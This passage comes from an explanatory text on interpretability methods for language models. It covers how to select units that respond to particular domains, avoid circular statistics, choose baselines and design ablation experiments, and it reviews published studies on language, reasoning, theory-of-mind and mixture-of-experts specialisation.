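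A strict threshold can increase the exaggeration for weak units. Suppose many units have a true d of 0.3, and a study with 200 texts per side requires a t above 5.2, which means an observed d above 0.52. Only about 1.4% of these units will pass, and their observed d will average about 0.56. The units really are selective, so the test has made no false discovery, but the published effect sizes would be almost twice the true value on average.

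Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that selecting units by their average activity over both domains can bias the comparison between domains if one has more data, even though the average seems unrelated to the difference. With 1,000 code texts and 100 legal texts, the legal average is noisier, so the selection favours units whose legal average is too high by chance, and these units will then appear selective for legal text.

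Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since the distortion from circularity may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim.

The standard solution is to divide the texts before looking at any activations. With 200 texts per domain, 100 could go into a selection set and 100 into an evaluation set. The researcher uses the selection set to choose the units and to settle anything else the results might influence, such as the pooling rule and the cut-off. The researcher then uses the evaluation set once, to calculate the reported effect sizes and p-values. If the researcher changes any of these choices after seeing the evaluation results, the evaluation texts have become selection data. Related texts, such as two versions of the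 same maths problem, should stay on the same side of the split.

The test to run on the evaluation set depends on the claim. For a claim about the selected units as a group, the researcher can put their activations on a common scale, average them within each text and run one test on the 200 text averages. Treating the 1,311 units as separate observations would be pseudoreplication again. For claims about individual units, the correction covers 1,311 tests instead of 131,072, so the Bonferroni threshold is 100 times less strict. This recovers some of the statistical power lost by splitting the texts.

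AlKhamissi and colleagues found their language units with one set of sentences and non-words and checked them with another. The units still responded most strongly to sentences, which is much better evidence of selectivity than the size of the top 1% of scores. The localiser with ten stories per condition is hard to split this way, since each half would have only five per condition.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small sample by rotating which texts are held out. The researcher must select the units again in each round. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran ten rounds, selecting units on 90% of the texts and testing them on the other 10%. The held-out difference was significant in at least nine rounds for three of their localisers, but in only five to seven for the strict versions that rank a unit by its weakest contrast. The stricter rule therefore gave less stable results in this study,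 though the rounds are not separate replications because they share most of their selection texts.

Grouping units by their initial measurements can also make an analysis circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who split neurons into groups by their initial activity and then find that the initially quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet by chance, so their measured activity would rise even if nothing had changed. The same would happen if someone sorted a model's units by selectivity before fine-tuning and compared the groups afterwards on new texts.

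### Large samples and small differences

With enough texts, almost any difference becomes significant. Code and legal writing differ in so many ways that few units will have exactly the same average on both. The null hypothesis is then false for nearly every unit, and the number of significant units depends largely on how much text the researcher collected. This table gives the smallest observed d that passes the Bonferroni threshold for 131,072 units, along with the corresponding AUC, assuming bell-shaped activations:

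| Texts per side | Smallest significant d | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 200,000 | 0.016 | 0.505 |

In the last row, a unit can pass the strictest correction even though a random code text activates it more than a random legal text only 50.5% of the time. That difference is too small to justify calling it a code unit.

A study should therefore report d on the evaluation set with a confidence interval. With 200 evaluation texts per side, the standard error of d is about 0.1, so an observed value of 0.50 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.70. The researcher can also set a minimum in advance, such as 0.2, and count only units whose whole interval lies above it. Unit A would qualify, but Unit B, with a d of 0.30 and an interval from 0.10 to 0.50, would not. If the study tests many units, the intervals need to be wider to account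 for the number of tests.

Summaries built from p-values don't show how strongly selective the units are. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues use a layer index that is close to the fraction of significant units. Suppose two layers of 4,096 units each have 2,000 significant units, measured on 240 texts per side. In the first layer, each of these units has a d of 0.3 and a p-value of about 0.001, so the sum of 1 − p is 1,998. In the second, each has a d of 2 and a p-value near zero, so the sum is 2,000. Both layers get an index of 0.488, although the significant units in the second are almost seven times as selective. The index would also rise in both layers with more texts. Plotting the distribution of d in each layer would show the difference.

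## Baselines that rule out other explanations for selective units

A code unit can pass a permutation test and show a large effect on held-out texts but still reveal little about what the model has learned. The test shows only that the unit's activations depend on whether a text is code or law. This might be because code contains more brackets, because all the code is in one format, or because almost any direction in the layer separates two such different sets of texts. We can check each explanation with a baseline, which repeats the analysis where only that explanation could produce the result.

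### Architecture and word identity

An untrained copy of the model has random weights, so any selectivity in its units comes from the architecture, the tokeniser and the texts. Its units can be surprisingly selective, because even an untrained model gives each token its own fixed vector.

Suppose we average the token vectors within each of 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all 12 tokens long, then compare the two groups on each coordinate with a t-test. Every sentence contains "the" once, no string contains it, and all other tokens are random. If the vectors' entries are normally distributed, about one coordinate in eight will pass the Bonferroni threshold of t = 5.2, and the top 1% will have a t above about 7.9. These coordinates are selective for sentences only because the random vector for "the" has a large entry there.

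AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, applied a language localiser to untrained transformers. The selected units matched human brain activity reasonably well. EPFL's *New preprint* (2024), a short summary of the work, attributes the match to tokenisation and to how attention combines information across tokens. Finding language-selective units that match brain activity is therefore not enough to show that training produced a language system.

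Word identity may explain much of this resemblance in trained models too. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared models with brain recordings from people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Activations that reflect context did not consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word vectors, though they explained some additional variation.

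There is more than one way to randomise a model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several altered versions of the Pythia models:

| Version | What it keeps from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Weights from before training | Architecture and tokeniser |
| All weights re-randomised | Also the average size and spread of the trained weights |
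| All except the embeddings re-randomised | Also the learned word vectors |
| Trained weights, but a new random vector each time a token occurs | Everything except word identity |

A language model wrote a description of each autoencoder feature and then used it to judge which highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the first three versions scored about as well as the trained model. The fourth scored close to chance, which suggests that consistent word vectors are enough to produce features that are easy to describe.

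However, features in the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are, as well as running randomised baselines.

For a localiser, the re-randomised model is probably the best baseline to start with, because untrained weights can differ greatly in scale from trained ones. The researcher should select units in several re-randomised copies, using the same texts and rules as for the trained model, and compare the two sets of units by their Cohen's d on held-out texts.

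Beating a random network still doesn't rule out a unit that has learned to detect brackets. A bag-of-words baseline, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, addresses this. For each text of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, we predict the unit's mean activation from the tokens alone:

predicted activation = (ā(w₁) + … + ā(w_T)) / T

Here ā(w) is the unit's average activation on token w in other texts, with both domains weighted equally. Suppose a unit activates at 4 on brackets and 0.5 on every other token, in both code and law. If brackets make up 20% of code tokens and 2% of legal tokens, the unit averages 1.2 on code and 0.57 on law. The baseline predicts exactly these values, so token frequencies alone explain why the unit looks selective. If the measured difference between domains is larger than the predicted one, the rest comes from context.

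When a token occurs in only one domain, we cannot tell whether the unit responds to the token or to its context. The safest course is to repeat the comparison on shared tokens only, and to report how much of the text they cover.

### Random axes

Almost any axis in the layer's activation space reflects some of the many differences between code and legal text, so a large search will find selective coordinates whether or not the model's own axes are special.

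To test for this, we multiply every token's activation vector by a random rotation matrix and then repeat the pooling, scoring and selection. The rotation should come before pooling, because maximum pooling and absolute values depend on the axes.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and the root-mean-square of their d values is 0.2. After a random rotation, the d values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the top 1% of coordinates have a d above 0.47 and the highest is about 0.7. In this layer, a code unit with a d of 0.7 is no more selective than the best of 4,096 random directions, however small its p-value. A unit with a d of 3 would be strong evidence that its axis is special.

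Massive activations can distort this comparison. A rotation spreads a value of 3,000 across all 4,096 coordinates, changing each by about 47. This extra variation can lower d along every rotated axis and make the original axes look better than they are. Researchers should therefore remove the affected tokens before making the comparison.

A residual-stream unit that beats the rotated axes may still owe its special position to the Adam optimiser rather than to any meaning.

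### Arbitrary labels

A flexible probe can learn almost any labelling of its inputs, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing this accuracy with the probe's accuracy on a control task, which only the probe itself could have learned. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build a control task for parts of speech. The researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and uses that label throughout the text, so "walk" might always be labelled an adjective. These labels don't reflect grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words.

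Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This describes the probe's result, not how selective a unit is. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as multi-layer probes and had higher selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks that always give a word the same label are unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy on such a task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unfamiliar words. A control that removes only the suspected shortcut is more informative.

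*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control gives every state at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases at the layers the paper focuses on. Their average advantage in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position.

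A search over 131,072 single units will probably find some that fit any real difference between two sets of texts. We can test this by splitting one domain in two. A random split should produce no more selective units than shuffled labels do. A harder test is to split the domain by a real but uninteresting difference, such as which software project a Python file comes from or which court issued a judgment.

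Suppose the units that best separate code from law have a d of 1.5 on new texts, and the units that best separate one Python project from another have a d of 1.4 with the same number of texts. The activations would then separate two Python projects almost as well as they separate code from law, so there would be little reason to think that the code units reflect a special division between domains.

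### Another format or source

A unit that responds to medicine should respond to medical questions in more than one format. Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this on six mixture-of-experts models, whose routers send each token to only a few experts. They used nine sets of texts, each combining a type of content with a format. For each set, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that added most to the residual stream. Two samples from the same set shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different sets shared 15% to 24%. Random selections would share 6.25%.

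This apparently strong evidence of domain specialisation could also reflect the format and mix of source datasets that samples from the same set share. The next table compares the overlaps of 61%, 67% and 35% mentioned earlier, all for samples with the same content, with the overlaps for samples with different content. The figures are averages over the six models and four selection rates from 1% to 12.5%. Random selections at these rates would share about 6%.

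| | Same content | Different content |
|---|---|---|
| Same format, open-ended text | 61% | 15% |
| Same format, multiple choice | 67% | 21% |
| Different format | 35% | 13% |

Zhou and colleagues do not report the 13%, but it follows from their other averages.

Content clearly matters, since two samples with the same content in different formats share 35% of their neurons, compared with 13% when both differ. Sharing only the format has a smaller effect, raising the overlap from 13% to between 15% and 21%. If the two effects added up, samples with the same content and format would share about 36% for open-ended text and 43% for multiple choice, but the actual figures are about 24 percentage points higher. Some neurons may respond to particular combinations of content and format, such as medical exam questions. But only the samples that match in both come from the same datasets, which could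 account for much of the extra overlap.

The 35% includes Chinese texts in two formats, which share a language rather than a subject. The two sets of medical texts provide cleaner evidence. At the 6.25% selection rate, they shared 41% to 52% of their neurons in five of the six models, more than any other pair of different sets.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether vocabulary explains the differences by repeating the analysis on the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample, which made up 9% to 16% of the text. The gap between same-set and different-set overlap was still 37 to 43 percentage points, or 74% to 91% of its original size. The same tokens therefore depend on different neurons in different contexts. However, context includes format, so this control doesn't replace the comparison across formats.

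Routing alone could also make the selected neurons differ between domains, if the router sent code and medicine to different experts but the neurons within each expert always had the same order of importance. Suppose each domain has 40 selected neurons. Expert 1 holds 30 of the code neurons and 10 of the medicine neurons, while expert 2 holds 10 and 30. If the order within each expert never changed, the domains would share 10 neurons in each expert, or 20 of 40. For the real models, this calculation predicts an overlap of 29% to 49% between sets. The observed overlap is only 15% to 24%, so the important neurons within an expert also change with the text.

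### Do domain experts exist?

Researchers disagree about whether whole experts specialise in domains. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* argues that they do. In each of ten models, it tripled the router's weight for the expert with the highest maths score. All ten models then improved by 3% to 45% on a sample of maths questions.

The paper's main weakness is how it chooses experts. It counts a token as specific to maths if the token strongly affects the model's loss on maths text, without checking other domains, so an expert that handles important tokens in every domain would also score highly. The paper compares its method with the unmodified model, another steering method and fine-tuning, but not with boosting a random expert. That would be the equivalent of using random units as a control in ablation experiments. Boosting a random expert seems unlikely to help all ten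 models, but we can't tell how much of the gain depends on choosing a maths expert.

The biology results add to the doubt. In GPT-OSS-20B, boosting the 20 highest-scoring experts raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, but boosting only the top five or ten lowered it to about 73.5%. If the score ranked experts by how much they specialise in biology, boosting only the top five or ten should also help.

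Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that no separate principle assigning experts to subjects is needed to explain why texts from different domains often use different experts. The router computes its scores by multiplying each token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts, and texts from different domains have different vectors.

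Wang and colleagues tested how far content determines the choice of experts by running 60 models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Repeated solutions to one problem by one model overlapped much more. The writer's style therefore seems to matter about as much as the problem. Because all the texts were maths, the experiment cannot show whether maths as a whole has its own experts.

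They also found that the choice of experts can depend on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating a response. In the late layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts when given as prompts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts, but by much more when the text included the model's responses. A study that records activations only on prompts could miss specialisation that appears during generation.

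Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They group the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and score, from 0 to 1, how far the tokens an expert receives, or makes more likely, differ from the layer's average.

Small samples inflate this score. An unspecialised expert that received 5,000 random tokens from 5,000 equally common clusters would miss some clusters by chance and score about 0.24. With 10 clusters, it would score almost zero. Herbst and colleagues therefore simulate a random expert that receives the same number of tokens from the layer's overall mix, and subtract its average score from the real expert's score.

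After this correction, experts in late layers still scored much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. For example, the bracket expert's output score rose from 0.049 to 0.349. Herbst and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains, but finer clusters almost always reveal larger differences, even without sampling noise. The broad clusters are also not necessarily subject areas, since one of the ten consists of word stems such as "analys" and "correl". A low score with ten clusters therefore doesn't rule out an expert that specialises in biology.

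Their test on new sentences is better evidence. They wrote sentences to match the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE, and most of these experts were among the eight in their layer that did most to promote the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the tested expert out 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts per token, so random selection would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time.

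Zhou and colleagues' results suggest how these findings could fit together. Between 28% and 40% of the neurons selected for a set of texts were selected for that set alone. For each set, 13% to 23% of experts contained an unusually large share of these exclusive neurons, and together these experts held 66% to 83% of the exclusive neurons. The router also used these experts 4 to 26 percentage points more for the matching texts than for others. So experts have preferences, but most contain neurons that matter for several domains.

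There is currently stronger evidence for narrow or mixed experts than for experts that specialise in a whole subject. The evidence for domain structure is better at the neuron level, although part of it may still be due to the choice of datasets.

The baselines differ in which explanations they can exclude:

| Baseline | What a clear win over it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained or re-randomised network | The architecture, tokeniser and random word vectors are enough | The unit has learned to detect a few words |
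| Bag of words | The unit responds only to which words occur | The unit responds to format or style |
| Randomly rotated axes | Any direction in the layer would do as well | The axis is special because of the optimiser, not its meaning |
| Control task for a probe | The probe succeeds by memorising words or using position | The probe uses another shortcut, or information the model ignores |
| Split within one domain | Any real difference between texts gives equally selective units | The units respond to a source or format that differs between the domains |
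| Same domain in another format and source | The unit responds only to one layout or dataset | The unit responds to the domain, but the model doesn't need it |
| Fixed neuron order within each expert | The router alone explains the differences between domains | Format or source changes which neurons matter |
| Simulated random expert | The expert looks specialised because it received few tokens | The expert specialises in certain words, not a domain |

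## Switching units off to test whether the model needs them

A unit can pass every baseline for code even if the model doesn't need it. We test whether the model needs a unit by ablation, which means overwriting the unit's activation while the model runs and measuring what gets worse. We select units on one set of texts, overwrite them at every token while the model does other tasks, and compare the model's score with its score when intact and its score when we overwrite control units instead. What the result means depends mostly on the replacement value and the choice of control units.

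### What to put in the unit's place

Most studies switch a unit off by setting its activation to zero. Suppose a unit averages 5.5 on code and 4.5 on legal text. Zeroing it changes its value by about 5 in both domains, although the domains differ by only 1. If later layers rely on a steady value of about 5, the model will get worse at everything. Replacing the activation with the unit's overall average of 5 changes it by only 0.5 and removes only the difference between code and legal text.

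Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that activations are seldom zero, so a drop in performance after zeroing a unit may come from the unnatural value rather than from the loss of the unit's information. Replacing the activation with its average usually does less harm, but the average can be unnatural too. A unit that is always either 0 or 10 can average 5, a value that later layers never receive from it in normal use. Activation patching avoids this by copying the unit's activation from a matched input, for example from "The key on the cabinet" into "The keys on the cabinet".

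Zeroing is especially risky in the residual stream, because the model rescales each token's vector before the next block reads it. If one entry is 3,000 and all the others together have a length of 64, zeroing the large entry makes every other entry about 47 times larger after rescaling. Zeroing one unit therefore changes everything the next block receives from that token. This probably partly explains why zeroing massive activations nearly halved Llama 2 7B's accuracy, while replacing them with their averages did no harm.

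### How many units, and compared with what

Removing more units does more damage, whichever units they are. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units for each of their 67 grammatical phenomena on half of the sentence pairs and set them to zero. They then used the other half to measure how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. These are the average drops in accuracy across seven models, in percentage points:

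| Share of units removed | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Switching off the selected 0.5% of units does more than five times as much damage as switching off a random 0.5%. At 5%, the damage is almost equal, so anyone who tested only 5% would have concluded that the selected units hardly matter.

The structure of the residual stream helps explain why random removal becomes so destructive. Zeroing a coordinate after any block erases everything earlier blocks have written to it. In a model with 32 blocks, zeroing a random 1% of the values in the block outputs affects about 27% of the coordinates at least once, and zeroing 5% affects about 81%.

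A coordinate's value carries over from block to block, so a coordinate that is selective after block 10 is often selective after block 11. A selected set therefore probably contains fewer distinct coordinates, each over a longer run of blocks. A good control would keep this pattern and change only the coordinates. For example, it could replace coordinate 17 with coordinate 902 in every block where the selected set contains coordinate 17.

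The control should also match the selected units in activation size, because zeroing a unit with an activation of 50 changes the computation more than zeroing one with an activation of 0.5. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses such controls to study how Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself after researchers have pushed its activations off course. It links this behaviour to 26 features from a sparse autoencoder and compares them with three sets of 26 random features, matched for how often and how strongly they are active. Removing the original features cut the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing the matched ones raised it slightly, to 4.2%. Both removals had similar effects on the quality of the model's first attempts, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the drop in self-correction.

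Kryvosheieva and colleagues drew their random units without such matching, but they repeated the experiment with mean replacement. Removing the selected units then lowered performance by 7.88 points, and removing the random ones lowered it by 5.82, so most of the difference between them disappeared. However, their version of mean replacement was unusual because they gave every removed unit the same value, the average over all units in all layers. In five of the seven models this average was very close to zero, so the method was nearly the same as zeroing. The extra damage from random units presumably came from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma, where many units would have received a value far from their own average. Replacing each unit's value with its own average would be a more informative test.

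### Why a drop on the target task is not enough

If removing the selected units disrupts the target task more than removing random units does, the selected units matter for that task, but they may matter just as much for everything else. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that removing key neurons for verbs changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. Before calling them verb neurons, we would also want to know how often removing them changes the tags of nouns.

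Testing a second task helps, but one task may simply be more fragile than the other. Suppose removing the code units lowers accuracy by 20 points on code and 2 points on law. The next step is to remove the law units, which could turn out in two ways:

| Units removed | Drop on code | Drop on law |
|---|---|---|
| Code units | 20 | 2 |
| Law units, first possibility | 18 | 3 |
| Law units, second possibility | 1 | 15 |

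In the first case, performance on code drops more whichever units we remove, so the code units have no special connection to code. The second case is a double dissociation, in which removing each set of units does more damage to its own domain. A difference in how fragile the tasks are cannot explain this, because the task that is damaged more depends on which units we remove.

Neuropsychologists reason about brain damage in the same way. AlKhamissi and colleagues point to people who have lost much of their language after damage to the brain's language areas but can still do arithmetic and reason about other minds. A double dissociation would also require people who lose arithmetic but keep language.

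A double dissociation is a matter of degree, since removing the law units may still make the model somewhat worse at code. It also requires both tasks to have room to get worse. A model that already performs at chance on legal questions cannot show a drop on them.

### Language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues popularised this approach for language models. Using their language localiser of 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, they ranked units in 18 models by Welch's t. In ten of these models, they set the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of units to zero. In a model the size of Llama 3 8B, 0.125% is only 164 units.

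The researchers measured the damage with three benchmarks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test whether a model prefers grammatical sentences, and GLUE tests broader language understanding. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of units at random from the rest of the model, with three random draws per model.

Removing 0.125% of units caused a large drop across the three collections, with a Cohen's d of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. With 1% removed, the models could barely produce text. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% of its units was removed instead. Within GLUE, performance fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than on two tests of inference.

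The paper does not describe matching the random units to the selected ones by layer or activation size. Switching off even a few units with very large activations can severely damage a model. In Llama 2 7B, one of the ten models, the two dimensions with massive activations account for only about 58 of the 131,072 block-output units, so a random 0.125% of units has about a 7% chance of including any of them. If the language localiser selected several, the comparison would be badly unequal. Welch's t does not in itself favour units with large activations, but the procedure does not exclude them, and Roh and colleagues found that removing the dimensions with the largest activations tends to do the most damage. Hanna and colleagues also raise the possibility that outlier units explain the result.

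Another result gives reason to suspect some general damage. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units cannot do any task presented in words, which they attribute to all of a language model's input being language. But when Han and colleagues removed the 0.1% of MLP neurons most important for a language task, accuracy fell by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on reasoning tasks. The models made grammatical mistakes but still largely reasoned correctly, so damaging a model's grammar need not destroy its ability to understand a question. The two experiments removed different numbers and types of units, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, the complete collapse at 1% seems more than the loss of a language system would cause.

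In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), damaged models reproduced the overall pattern of errors that people with aphasia make when naming pictures. Damaging randomly chosen units matched this pattern as well as damaging the same number of units chosen with a localiser, so human-like errors would not settle whether the localiser found the right units.

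### Reasoning and social units

AlKhamissi and colleagues also switched off the top 1% of units identified by their localisers for demanding reasoning and theory of mind, again in ten models. They tested the reasoning units on 4,914 multiple-choice maths questions from the MATH benchmark and expected accuracy to fall most on the harder questions. They tested the social units on ToMi, a set of short stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another character is away.

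The expected pattern appeared in only three models for reasoning and four for theory of mind. The reported p-values cover only these models, which stood out because they showed the effect, so the p-values overstate the evidence. Testing units on the same texts used to select them causes the same problem.

Jamaa and colleagues, from the same research group, followed up with a study of 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same two localisers and set 1% of units to zero. Their controls were 15 random sets of units per model and the 1% of units with the lowest t-values. They measured theory of mind with three text benchmarks, and mathematical reasoning with one text benchmark and two that included images.

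Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or the random ones. The results also did not separate the two abilities. Removing the arithmetic units did more damage than removing the social units on all three social benchmarks, whereas a dissociation would show roughly the reverse.

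T-values can be negative, so the units with the lowest values respond more strongly to the control texts. Jamaa and colleagues describe these bottom units as the least activated and find the damage from removing them unexpected. For the arithmetic localiser, though, the bottom units respond more strongly to sums with small numbers, and it would not be surprising if a model needed some of them for maths.

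Text length may also have contributed. Jamaa and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens, and some models split numbers into single digits, which makes the harder sums longer. A unit with a massive activation at the first token would have a lower average on the harder sums because that activation is averaged over more tokens. This difference hardly varies from prompt to prompt, so the unit would get an extremely low t-value and fall into the bottom set. A unit with a massive negative activation would fall into the top set. Removing either could damage almost any ability, which would explain the result on MATH and why removing the arithmetic units harmed social reasoning. This explanation is untested, but listing the average activation size of the units in each set would be an easy way to check it.

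### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a strong result for language and a weak one for reasoning and theory of mind, and Jamaa and colleagues tested only reasoning and theory of mind. The main question is why the result for language was so much stronger.

The contrast between sentences and non-words is very large, and the benchmarks measure roughly what this contrast isolates. The theory-of-mind localiser has only ten stories per condition, and the arithmetic localiser may mostly pick out units that respond to the size of numbers.

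Different scoring methods may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so a badly damaged model falls to about chance, which is 50% on a question with two options. Jamaa and colleagues required the model to write the correct letter, and a damaged model can write something else and score zero. General damage therefore lowers scores more under this method, which makes any difference between sets of units harder to see.

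The statistics also differ, because AlKhamissi and colleagues analysed models one by one, while Jamaa and colleagues tested averages over all the models. Such an average could easily obscure a few models with specialised units, and with only 11 models, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two kinds of removal do equal damage. Still, the follow-up has better controls, so it seems fair to conclude that these two localisers do not reliably find units that reasoning depends on.

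### Better localisers for theory of mind

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether larger and more varied sets of stories would do better. They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics (understanding what a speaker implies, as in irony or hints). If models do, removing the theory-of-mind units should harm both abilities but leave general language ability intact.

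The study used eight localisers to select units in 20 models, then set the selected units to zero, up to 1% of the total. The controls were the same number of units with t-values closest to zero. Each model was tested on 19 to 24 theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets, chosen because the intact model performed above chance on them. The study also tested grammar and simple inference to measure general language ability.

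These are the averages over all models and localisers, on the scale of the regression they fitted, where a higher number means a bigger loss:

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind: loss from selected units | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory of mind: extra loss compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics: loss from selected units | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
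| Pragmatics: extra loss compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language: loss from selected units | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Pragmatics: extra loss compared with general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Removing the selected units does more damage than removing the controls, which is an improvement on the earlier results. But only about a quarter of that damage is specific to the selected units, since removing the least selective units causes most of it too. The evidence that general language ability survives is also weak, because the interval for the change in that ability includes both zero and losses as large as those for theory of mind.

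The advantage over the control units came mainly from three of the eight localisers, two based on false beliefs and one on economic games. In a further analysis of selected models, removing these units harmed the tracking of object locations about as much as theory of mind. False-belief stories usually require the reader to remember where someone left something, so the units may well support this more basic skill. The study provides reasonable evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share some units, but much weaker evidence that those units are specifically social.

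### Can a model lose one domain and keep the others?

Armstrong and colleagues removed the neurons for each domain in turn and measured the damage in every domain, as a test for double dissociation requires. In three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they zeroed the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest share of activity in one domain. Before selecting neurons, they excluded the 0.1% with the highest average activation from both the domain sets and the random control. This partly matches the sets for activation size, but they drew only one random set.

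For English, Spanish, Chinese and code, removing a domain's neurons harmed the model almost only on that domain. In the three models, it raised the loss there by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats more than removing random neurons did. An increase of 3.37 nats means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 29. The average effect on the other three domains was between −0.06 and 0.01 nats. In the most extreme case, removing Mistral 7B's Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English.

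The effects of removing neurons were clearly less specific to the target for academic subjects than for languages. A probe could identify the subject of a question with over 85% accuracy, yet removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others. The largest ratio of the first drop to the second in any model was 2.4. The paper calls the subject-level pattern flat, which is a little strong, since accuracy did fall more on the subject's own questions on average. But removing the elementary science neurons affected all the subjects.

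Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English text share few tokens, so training on one does not change most of the neurons used for the other. Biology and physics questions are both in English and use similar vocabulary.

They also found that removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. This could mean that maths depends on skills learned from code, but worked solutions are also full of digits and symbols that are common in code. The smaller effects are hard to interpret because there were only 150 problems. For example, removing the Chinese neurons from Llama 3.2 3B lowered accuracy by 10 points, only about twice the standard error. The paper attributes this drop to Chinese maths texts in the model's training data, but it may be partly chance.

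Wu and colleagues found a less consistent separation between languages. They removed Chinese and English neurons from 17 models and measured the loss on 44 sentences per language. Only five models showed a full double dissociation. They ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the output. When they ranked by the difference in activation between the languages instead, the imbalance reversed, so claims about which language has the more separate neurons depend on the ranking method.

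Han and colleagues provide the best evidence for separation within a single language. For each of their 46 tasks, they wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated each neuron's effect as

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂s/∂a

where a and a′ are the neuron's activations on the two problems, and s is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. They replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons with their values from the other problem and tested the model on every other task. These are the average drops in accuracy over six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters:

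| Neurons removed | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Switching off each set of units harmed its own domain more, and replacing the activations with zero or the average gave similar results. The figure for formal reasoning is probably somewhat inflated, because nine of its 20 tasks are arithmetic and some are versions of the same problem in words and symbols. The social result is the weakest in absolute terms, but still a clearer dissociation than the theory-of-mind localisers produced.

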